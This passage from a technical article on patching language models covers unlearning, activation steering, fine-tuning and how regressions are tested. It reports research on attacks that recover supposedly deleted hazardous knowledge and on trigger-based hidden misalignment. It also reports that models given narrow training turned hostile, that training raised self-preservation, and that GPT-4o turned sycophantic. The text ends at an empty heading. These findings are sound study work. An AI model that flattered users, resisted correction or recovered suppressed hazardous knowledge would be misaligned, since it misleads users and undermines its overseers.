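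That argument covers fine-tuning but not prompts, which any chatbot user can write. In one experiment in *SoK*, an automated search for adversarial text recovered 54 percent of the forgotten knowledge without access to the model's weights. A provider that accepts suppression therefore also has to test against determined users. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer reapply the patch.

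Some newer methods hold up better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's activations, which further training easily restores. Its own method, Minor Component Unlearning, targets the minor directions, and much less knowledge came back in tests on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found that the robustness of edits and unlearning also differed starkly depending on how the researchers chose which parts of the model to train. Hase and colleagues had found that tracing where a fact is stored hardly helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but they didn't measure how hard the edit was to undo, and localisation may be more useful for that.

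The most convincing removal so far has to be set up before training. Anthropic trained a model with a method called GRAM, which routes what the model learns about each of four sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the capability about as well as filtering that material out of the training data, and made it about as hard for an attacker to restore by retraining. General performance didn't drop. Developers can't use this method on a finished model that lacks the modules, and most patches are for such models.

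### Telling removal from suppression

A low score on the forgotten material can mean that the old behaviour is gone or only suppressed, and a successful attempt to bring the material back can be just as ambiguous. On one TOFU test with a three-billion-parameter model, the unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) left a forgetting score of 0.010, compared with 0.615 for the next-best method (lower is better). The method still did worse when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten material. That does not show the material was only suppressed, because the fine-tuning supplies the answers and a model that had never seen them would learn them too.

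The best control is a model trained from the start without the material. If the unlearned model recovers the answers faster than this control when both get the same training, some of the knowledge was probably still there. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison on a Llama 2 model. Its DareU method resisted relearning better than older methods, but not as well as a model retrained without the data. Retraining a large commercial model would cost far too much, so the control is practical mainly for small models or for facts added late in training.

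Another test needs fewer resources. The forgotten facts are split into two groups, neither of which can be inferred from the other, and the model is retrained on one group and tested on the other. 新智元 describes a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which accuracy on the second group returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. The retraining couldn't have taught the model those answers, so their recovery is much stronger evidence of suppression than relearning the deleted text itself.

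Attacks on the input need a control too. One type optimises the numbers fed into the model instead of using ordinary words, and *SoK* warns that it is powerful enough to make a model produce facts it has never seen. Running the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge would show whether the attack can produce the facts by itself.

One clean recovery of the old behaviour is enough to show that a patch suppressed at least some of it. Failed attempts to recover the behaviour are evidence that it is gone, but they can't prove it. That evidence is stronger when the testers had access to the weights and tried several unrelated approaches.

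## Comparison with retraining, prompting and product updates

Any fix to a language model can break something else, so the regressions described so far are not alone a reason to avoid internal patches. A developer who rejects a patch still has to correct the fault, usually by training the model further or by changing the system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation. The choice depends on whether a patch breaks more than these alternatives do when it corrects the fault equally well.

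Side effects should be compared between fixes that work equally well, because a fix that does nothing has no side effects. GRACE, a method for editing facts, left every unrelated answer intact after 1,000 edits, but hardly any of its edits worked. Few studies compare fixes with exactly equal success, but several report enough figures for a rough comparison.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same targets

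Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set steering, prompting and fine-tuning the same task on Gemma models with two and nine billion weights. Each method had to bring a given concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions, and there were 500 concepts. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

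$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method therefore loses points if it inserts the concept but ruins the answer.

| Method | Average AxBench score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Steering with a difference of means | 0.239 |
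| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Difference of means, the method used to compute many refusal vectors, scored about a quarter as high as prompting here. Increasing the steering strength made the models follow their instructions less well. The last row may be too pessimistic, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a partial rebuttal, reports that autoencoder features can match LoRA if researchers select and label them properly.

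Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and training, and reported separately how well each produced the concept and how much it damaged the answer. A single score would not distinguish a method that failed to produce the concept from one that produced it but damaged the answer. The table gives their results for the nine-billion-parameter model on English instructions, as changes on the same two-point scales. A-PSR is a steering method that uses trained vectors and adjusts their strength at each token.

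| Gemma-2-9B | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored to the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts, others 50) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The tailored prompt did very little damage relative to its effect. Steering with the difference of means had less than half that effect and caused ten times the loss of relevance. But steering can do better than some alternatives. A-PSR was about as effective as the fixed prompt and kept answers much more relevant, and it had a far larger effect than LoRA for about the same damage.

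On the two-billion-parameter model, LoRA and a steering method called FLAS had almost the same effect (1.08 and 1.06), but FLAS reduced relevance by more than twice as much (0.67 compared with 0.30). Full fine-tuning, however, did more damage than LoReFT, another learned steering method, at a similar level of success. The specific method seems to matter at least as much as whether the developer uses steering or training.

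Yang and colleagues also combined eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety, into one average. To check whether the result depended on the weights, they tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8 percent of them, no other method had both a larger effect than the tailored prompt and a smaller average side effect. When a few side effects carried most of the weight, that share fell to 89 percent on the smaller model and 92 percent on the larger one, so a developer who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might reasonably choose another method.

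These experiments favour prompting partly because it is easy to ask in words for a named concept, and the prompts included an instruction to mention it even where it made no sense. Jailbreaks are written to get around instructions, so another instruction may be less effective against them. The task also partly explains the loss of relevance, because an answer about baking that has to mention volcanoes will probably be less relevant.

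### Targeted edits compared with fine-tuning

A targeted edit to a single fact can cause fewer side effects than fine-tuning. In the *Mirage* experiments on Llama-3-8b, ROME and plain fine-tuning succeeded about equally often, but ROME left far more unrelated answers unchanged. When the prompt mentioned the edited subject, however, ROME did much more damage than constrained fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning fix was less complete.

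For code, Gu and colleagues found that ASTRA's side effects were about the same as a low-rank method's on the two larger models and worse on the smallest.

Some weight edits are themselves made by fine-tuning. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, trains two copies of a model, one to show a behaviour and one to show its opposite. If $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ are the resulting weights, the edit to the original weights $\theta_0$ is

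$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

with a negative $\alpha$ to reduce the behaviour. Changes that both training runs made, such as adopting the style of the training answers, cancel out in the subtraction.

The researchers compared the weight edit with activation steering on flattery, using questions unlike those in the training data. Activation steering had a weak effect, while the weight edit changed the content of the model's answers as well as their tone. In a second test, they took a model whose training on school mathematics had taught it never to refuse such questions, and tried to make it refuse harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The weight edit worked, but activation steering built from the same examples of refusal did not. Mixing those examples into the original training also worked surprisingly well, so the weight edit's success may be partly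 due to training on refusals rather than to the weight arithmetic.

The paper reports that the weight edit often achieved broader control before general abilities declined. This is good evidence that the edit is a more complete fix, but only weak evidence that it causes fewer regressions. The researchers acknowledge that they checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions, which did not predict how a model writes in other steering experiments. They also compared the edit with only one method of activation steering.

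### Steering during training instead of afterwards

A developer who controls training can use a steering vector to prevent a fault. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that brought out three traits: malice, sycophancy and making things up. Subtracting a trait's vector after training reduced the trait but could also lower the model's MMLU score. Adding the vector during training limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU.

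Adding the unwanted vector works because training adjusts the weights only as far as needed to fit the data. If the vector already pushes the model towards inventing things, the weights don't have to change to produce that behaviour. The developer removes the vector once training ends.

*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* compares steering a model during training with steering it afterwards. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6 to 93 percent but also made it hallucinate more. When steering was strong enough to bring hallucination back down to its original level, accuracy on the new facts was 79 percent with steering during training and 37 percent with steering afterwards.

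The same vector removed the same fault both times, so the 42-point difference comes from when and how strongly the researchers applied it. Steering after training acts on every answer, including the correct ones the model had just learned. The measure of invention came from only 20 questions with ten answers each, and MMLU was the only check on general ability. Still, this is one of the clearest results against patching a finished model when retraining is an option.

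### Retraining also changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can have much stranger side effects than a patch that makes a model refuse harmless questions about shelves. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, Nature Asia's summary of their paper in *Nature*, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, the trained model could answer that AI should enslave humanity.

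Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it depends on how the code is presented as well as on the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a finding by Betley and colleagues that the effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger, the hostile answers also appeared only with the trigger, so tests without it would have missed them.

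Narrow training can cause misalignment even when it changes the model only slightly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that found this effect across model families and sizes, even when training was limited to a rank-one change, the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. The cause and strength of the effect are still disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow training, but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data, such as answer length.

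Steering can only partly repair the harm done by retraining. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Two methods of steering the model towards honesty lowered that rate to 24.2 and 20.8 percent. The steered models scored 79.4 and 74.6 percent on an honesty test, compared with 56.3 percent for the original model, so a developer who looked only at that test would have thought they were better than the original.

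Prevention again worked better than later repair. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the broad misalignment that follows narrow training to a small set of directions already present in the model before that training. Removing those directions from the activations throughout training lowered broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while editing the weights afterwards did not remove the tendency.

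A developer who retrains a model to fix a fault would normally use good examples, so 20 percent is not an estimate of the usual risk. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets do not cause comparable misalignment. These versions can still cause some problems.

### How far ordinary fixes spread

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and willingness to help with harmful requests. They strengthened one trait at a time in three open models and measured all the others. To strengthen the traits, they used system prompts, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for showing the trait.

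The average change in the other traits was about a quarter of the change in the intended one, and this proportion was similar for every method, including prompting. Well-intentioned changes also had harmful side effects. Fine-tuning models to be more cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale. Training models to claim that they were sentient increased self-preservation by 1.10.

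Some of the change had little to do with the chosen trait. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on neutral data still shifted its traits by about half the size of a typical side effect. Across the fine-tuning runs, the model tended to move back towards the version from before it was trained as an assistant, and on average it refused fewer harmful requests. A company that retrains a chatbot to correct one answer may therefore weaken its refusals, whatever the new examples are about. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

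They did not test activation steering. The nearest equivalent test is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, where steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others, out of 66. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so altering the activations was not enough by itself to cause these effects.

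One of these two studies measures the average side effect relative to the intended change, and the other counts the side effects large enough to detect. Their results therefore don't establish that steering affects other traits more than training does. Settling the question would require one experiment that applied steering and training to the same traits and adjusted them until the intended change was equal.

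Patches to the software around a model also cause regressions. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites the prompts, tools and control code of AI agents after they fail. Fix rates were similar for all three types of patch, at 57 to 59 percent. Regression rates were 14 percent for prompts and control code and 19 percent for tools. When the researchers regrouped the patches, those that only altered written instructions had a regression rate of 17 percent, compared with 8 percent for those that changed what the software could do. They call the first group "steering patches", but these change text and do not involve activations. Both rates were measured on the same batch of tasks that the system used to make the patches, so they are weak evidence of how much the patches harm other tasks.

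### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best public account of a hidden regression in a widely used chatbot concerns a training update, not an internal patch. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

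The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none had explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to approve a release, and it launched the update because users had responded well. The good scores did not reveal the problem, just as exam results did not reveal the refusals of harmless questions in the experiments by Canesse and colleagues.

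OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Patches can interact in the same way, as the combined edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B did, but a developer can switch off a steering vector and leave everything else the same. It is much harder to isolate one change in a finished training run.

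On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day and was the lasting fix. Any developer who keeps the old model can use both remedies.

The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some users. It had said little about this update because it expected the change to be small, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

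Steering against sycophancy would not necessarily have caused fewer regressions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that the usual steering vector for sycophancy, built from pairs of flattering and honest answers, lowers the model's accuracy when the user is right. A model that resists wrong users may also argue with correct ones. In the two models tested, vectors for sceptical characters reduced sycophancy without that loss.

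### Internal patches in commercial products

The most famous public use of steering was a demonstration by Anthropic in May 2024. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and briefly let people talk to the resulting model, Golden Gate Claude, which steered conversations on almost any subject towards the bridge. This showed the public that a feature can control a commercial model, but Anthropic wasn't correcting a fault, and the model appealed to people because the change affected unrelated conversations.

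Repair results are more encouraging for larger open models. Activation capping limits how far a model's activations can drift from those associated with its role as a helpful assistant.

 

*Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that capping reduced harmful answers from 83 to 41 percent in Qwen3 32B and from 65 to 33 percent in Llama 3.3 70B. Both models still gave many harmful answers. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence stayed the same or rose slightly, but these tests wouldn't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

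None of these experiments tracked an internal patch through months of use in a commercial product, so they don't show whether any company relies on one or how often such patches have to be withdrawn. They also don't show what happens when a company retrains the underlying model. A steering vector made for the old version may no longer point in the right direction, so the company would have to retest it after every update. OpenAI could describe its mistake in detail because it had user ratings, testers' comments and an earlier version for comparison. Without similar records for internal patches, we can't say whether they cause more problems in use than the training updates they might replace.

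## How regressions are found and how much a passed test rules out

Developers cannot test a patched model on every prompt, so they have to judge from a limited set of tests how it will behave on the rest. Test-suite adequacy is the degree to which passing those tests justifies believing that the behaviour is correct in general. Software engineers estimate it mainly through coverage and mutation testing.

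### Coverage and mutation testing in software

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Decision coverage is the same measure for branches, the points where the program can take different paths. A test can't find a bug in a line it never executes, but it can easily execute a faulty line without exposing the fault. Most of libtiff's test scripts would have added to coverage without checking an image.

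Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a reversed condition or a deleted call. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Some mutants behave the same as the original. For example, if a loop counts up by one and stops when the counter equals 10, changing the condition to "at least 10" makes no difference. No test can detect such a mutant, so the score should exclude it, but a person usually has to identify these mutants.

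Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs and counted how many mutants each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the number of mutants caught, and stricter kinds of coverage were no better predictors. They recommend using coverage to find parts of a program that need more tests, but not as a target.

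Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that comparing test suites of equal size is unrealistic because coverage and size normally rise together. In their data on 231 real bugs, suites with higher coverage or mutation scores were larger and more likely to catch the bug. What the tests check matters too. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites a study of Java programs in which the number of assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected one, was strongly correlated with how well the tests worked.

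More recent evidence suggests that coverage and mutation scores are better for judging tests meant to catch regressions than tests meant to find existing faults. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods. Both measures were informative when the current code was correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes. When the code might already contain the bug, coverage was unreliable, and mutation testing didn't apply because it requires tests that the current code passes. Yu and colleagues found a similar difference in program repair, where tests recorded from the old program caught regressions but not incomplete fixes.

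### Why neuron coverage was a poor substitute

A single prompt runs nearly all of a language model's code, so statement coverage is close to useless for it. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons with activation above } t \text{ on at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

In the paper's experiments, a few inputs ran all of a network's code but activated less than 34 percent of its neurons, so the new measure, the share of neurons activated, looked more demanding than the share of code run.

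Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold $t$. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67 percent at $t=0$ and 17 percent at $t=0.75$. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks that classified images or steered cars, and compared each suite's neuron coverage with how often its altered images caused the network to make mistakes. Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. For unaltered inputs, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant link between coverage and the number of mistakes a test set exposed.

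A newer measure called NLC replaces the threshold with the spread of each layer's activations. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that NLC can fall when a developer adds tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests at 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite can't find fewer bugs. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop adding tests.

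A better formula might not help much. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that a test set may activate most of a network's neurons because it resembles the training data, in which case it probably shares that data's gaps. None of these experiments involved language models, but the same weakness would apply. A set of prompts could activate every neuron that a weight edit changed and still omit a question that the model now answers wrongly because of the edit.

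Mutation testing is easier to adapt to language models. A developer can damage a model on purpose and check whether the acceptance tests fail. The version of Llama that Canesse and colleagues patched with CAST would be a good model to use for this, because MMLU did not detect its over-refusal. If the tests pass on this version, they would probably also miss a similar regression in the next patch.

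### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a patched model passes $n$ independent tests, drawn at random from some kind of prompt, without a single failure. If its true failure rate on such prompts is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

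A hundred tests with no failures rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, and a service that answers a million such requests a day could still fail on a hundred of them. If one test in $n$ fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so reaching 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 tests.

The bound applies only to the kind of prompt sampled. For example, finding no failures in 30,000 answers to general-knowledge questions doesn't bound how often the model refuses to explain a pipe shelf.

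The tests also have to be independent, but reworded variants of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. PatchBench has 50 dangerous requests per model, which make 1,000 prompts when combined with their variants. If a patched model refused all of them, setting $n$ to 1,000 would give a bound of 0.3 percent. It is safer to count each request and its variants as one test. Then $n$ is 50, and the bound is about 6 percent on the share of such requests with at least one failure among their variants.

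Reusing the tests to choose the patch also invalidates the calculation. A patch with a 3 percent failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing a hundred tests. A developer who tries twenty such patches on the same hundred tests should expect about one to pass, and will probably release that one.

Finally, whatever marks the 30,000 answers will make mistakes. If it misses one failure in seven, as WildGuard did with refusals, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $3.5/n$.

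### How an average hides change

A model gets some exam questions wrong even before a patch, so the developer compares its scores before and after. On the full MMLU exam, which has 14,042 questions, a fall of 0.07 percentage points, like the one CAST caused in Llama, is a net loss of about ten right answers. The score would fall by the same amount whether the patch broke ten answers and corrected none or broke 510 and corrected 500.

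Each of those broken answers is a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term in a study of image classifiers. The negative flip rate is the fraction of tested items that are negative flips.

Yan and colleagues found that a replacement network can be no less accurate overall and still misclassify many images that the old one got right. They compared two copies of the same network, trained the same way from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4 percent of the images, so replacing one with the other would change about 5.2 percent of all images from right to wrong, which is called the negative flip rate. Replacing an old network with a far more accurate one still caused negative flips on about 3 percent of the images.

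Focal distillation reduces negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images the old one got right. It lowered the negative flip rate between two similar networks from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 percent. Ordinary distillation lacks this extra weight, so it also pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes.

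An internal patch has an advantage here because it modifies the old model instead of replacing it. At zero strength the patch causes no negative flips, and a developer can limit how many to accept. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies such a limit to a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions. The added component can only replace an answer with an abstention, and the researchers set its threshold by how many correct answers it loses on images reserved for this calibration. A refusal patch could use the same approach.

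*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea beyond right and wrong answers. It introduces robustness negative flips, cases where the old model withstood an attack on an input and the new one doesn't. Goyal and Daumé's steered models regressed in this way when they became less resistant to jailbreaks.

### Testing whether losses exceed gains

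Statisticians have a standard test for before-and-after results on the same items, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947. It ignores every item on which the two models agree. Let $b$ be the number of negative flips and $c$ the number of answers the patch corrected. If the patch made the model neither better nor worse, flips in each direction should be equally likely, and the statistic

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

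should exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact version that asks only whether the new model is worse. It gives the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. The two explanations for the fall of 0.07 points get very different verdicts:

| Negative flips ($b$) | Answers corrected ($c$) | Net change | McNemar statistic | Exact probability |
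|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 10.0 | 0.001 |
| 510 | 500 | −10 | 0.1 | 0.39 |

Under McNemar's test, ten losses with no gains are strong evidence that the patch made the model worse at the exam, while 510 losses against 500 gains are almost none. Yet the patch in the second row changed about a hundred times as many answers. The test detects a decline in accuracy, so it can miss a patch that fails badly on locality if the gains roughly offset the losses.

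For Syed's larger edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which broke 20 HumanEval problems and repaired 14, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.2, so the apparent loss could easily be chance. The test would correctly show that the 1,023-weight edit to the same model by Hu and colleagues was a huge improvement, but it would not show that the edit also lost some right answers.

### How many flips are normal

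In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue for counting the answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. When they quantised models by rounding the weights, accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed in one direction or the other.

Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a multiple-choice question has one right option and several wrong ones, because models are less sure of their wrong answers. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often. On MMLU, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model gave its chosen option an average lead of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One kind of four-bit rounding changed 13.2 percent of this model's wrong answers and 5.0 percent of its right ones, and a changed wrong answer has at least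 a one in three chance of becoming right.

Perplexity has the same weakness because it averages over tokens. If a patch makes some tokens more likely and others less likely by similar amounts, perplexity hardly changes. A perplexity check can therefore detect a collapsed model but miss a lot of smaller damage.

Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip when the model hasn't changed. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on 25,282 questions with random word choice switched off, and 1.3 percent of the answers flipped. Using different hardware or software raised that to as much as 2.8 percent. Computers round numbers at each step, so adding them in a different order can slightly alter the result and change a close decision. The team also found two compressed versions of this model with almost the same flip rate, 8.7 and 9.0 percent, but only the second was significantly less accurate,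 by 0.79 points.

That is a good argument against a fixed limit on flips, and accuracy may be enough for a company that only wants a cheaper model of the same quality. But a patch is supposed to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, so flips matter even when they cancel out and leave accuracy the same. At the 1.3 percent rate, about 180 of 14,042 answers would flip without any patch. If 1,010 flipped in the patched model, the patch would have caused most of them. The developer has to measure the normal rate for the particular model and tests.

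Kübler and colleagues also suggest shortening the test by dropping questions whose results rarely change. They ran the original model ten times, with some randomness added, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, and found 5,604 whose result never changed. The remaining questions still included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by heavy compression. Dropping questions this way is riskier when testing internal patches, because compression acts like noise and mostly changes answers the model only narrowly favored, while a weight edit can change an answer the model gave with high confidence, as ROME is designed to do.

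Comparing probabilities instead of answers catches changes too small to flip an answer. It also avoids the oracle problem because it needs no answer key. But the size of a probability shift is hard to translate into practical terms. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured 802 compressed or disturbed configurations and found that the mathematical limit on flips for a given shift in probabilities is several times higher than the number compression actually causes.

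### Searching for changes nobody listed

These methods all need someone to choose the questions and decide what to measure. PatchBench can detect wrongful refusals because its designers expected them and included harmless neighbours, and the studies of uncertainty after edits found unstable answers because they sampled answers to each question repeatedly. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) tries to find changes without specifying them in advance.

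The researchers first give the original and the changed model the same prompts and collect short written answers from both. The prompts come from three collections. Persona has 135 categories of statements about attitudes and personality, and the models say whether they would make each statement. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions. BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences, which the models finish. The researchers group the prompts by topic, keeping Persona's own categories and sorting TruthfulQA into 15 groups and BOLD into 50.

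For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how the models' answers differ, for example, that the changed model more often describes entertainers as politicians.

A second language model then tests the hypothesis on prompts that GPT-5 didn't see. It reads one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The researchers summarise the ratings as an AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless hypothesis and 1 for one that always tells the two models apart.

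With 135 hypotheses, about seven would pass an ordinary 5 percent significance test by luck alone. To prevent this, Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the hypotheses by p-value, the probability of getting ratings at least that favourable if the hypothesis were useless. It then finds the last hypothesis in the ranking that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\times 0.05$$

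and accepts that one and all those above it. Here $M$ is the number of hypotheses and $i$ the position in the ranking. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the accepted hypotheses should be false discoveries. GPT-5 finally summarises the accepted hypotheses as a few themes.

To test the method, the team secretly instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone who wants power. Across 36 personas and four runs each, at least one accepted hypothesis always identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other subjects.

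### What the audit found

Pope and colleagues audited three real changes: training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, applying ten ROME edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B, and training Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Accepted hypotheses | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
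| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ROME edits were small factual changes. One changed the theatre director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and others changed a university or the year a locomotive entered service. Afterwards the model often digressed into politics in Albania, Belarus or the USSR, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also answered ordinary statements as if they were items in a psychological questionnaire. On ethical questions, it more often favoured dominance and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

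A conventional benchmark would have missed nearly all of this. When Pope and colleagues measured only how likely the models were to answer "yes" or "no" to the Persona statements, the average shift was about 0.015. On statements about escaping from a restricted environment, the shift was about 0.01, even though references to imprisonment had begun to appear in the edited model's written answers.

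The edits succeeded 98 percent of the time, but the average locality score was only 80 percent, so the standard editing tests showed that something was wrong without identifying the problem. The team suggests that the drift in subject matter comes from the edits. An edit about Tirana accounts for the drift toward Albania. Another edit involved Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, and a third involved a Soviet missile. No edit mentioned Belarus. Because all ten edits were in the model at once, the experiment can't show which edit caused which change, or whether one edit alone would have caused the drift.

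The ethical change should be treated with more caution than the drift towards Albania. A hypothesis usually combines several differences, and it can pass because one of them is enough to identify the model, even if the rest are wrong. GPT-5 summarized these hypotheses into themes, and nobody tested the themes separately. The result is a good reason to test the edited model's ethics directly, but it doesn't establish how much they changed.

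After the Harry Potter unlearning, the audit found consistent damage only on BOLD's unfinished sentences. The model more often left blanks, gave vague completions or got facts wrong. The effect was mild, and the highest AUC was 0.644. The audit found nothing on Persona, which also suggests that the method doesn't produce false positives when there is little to find.

### What the audit can miss

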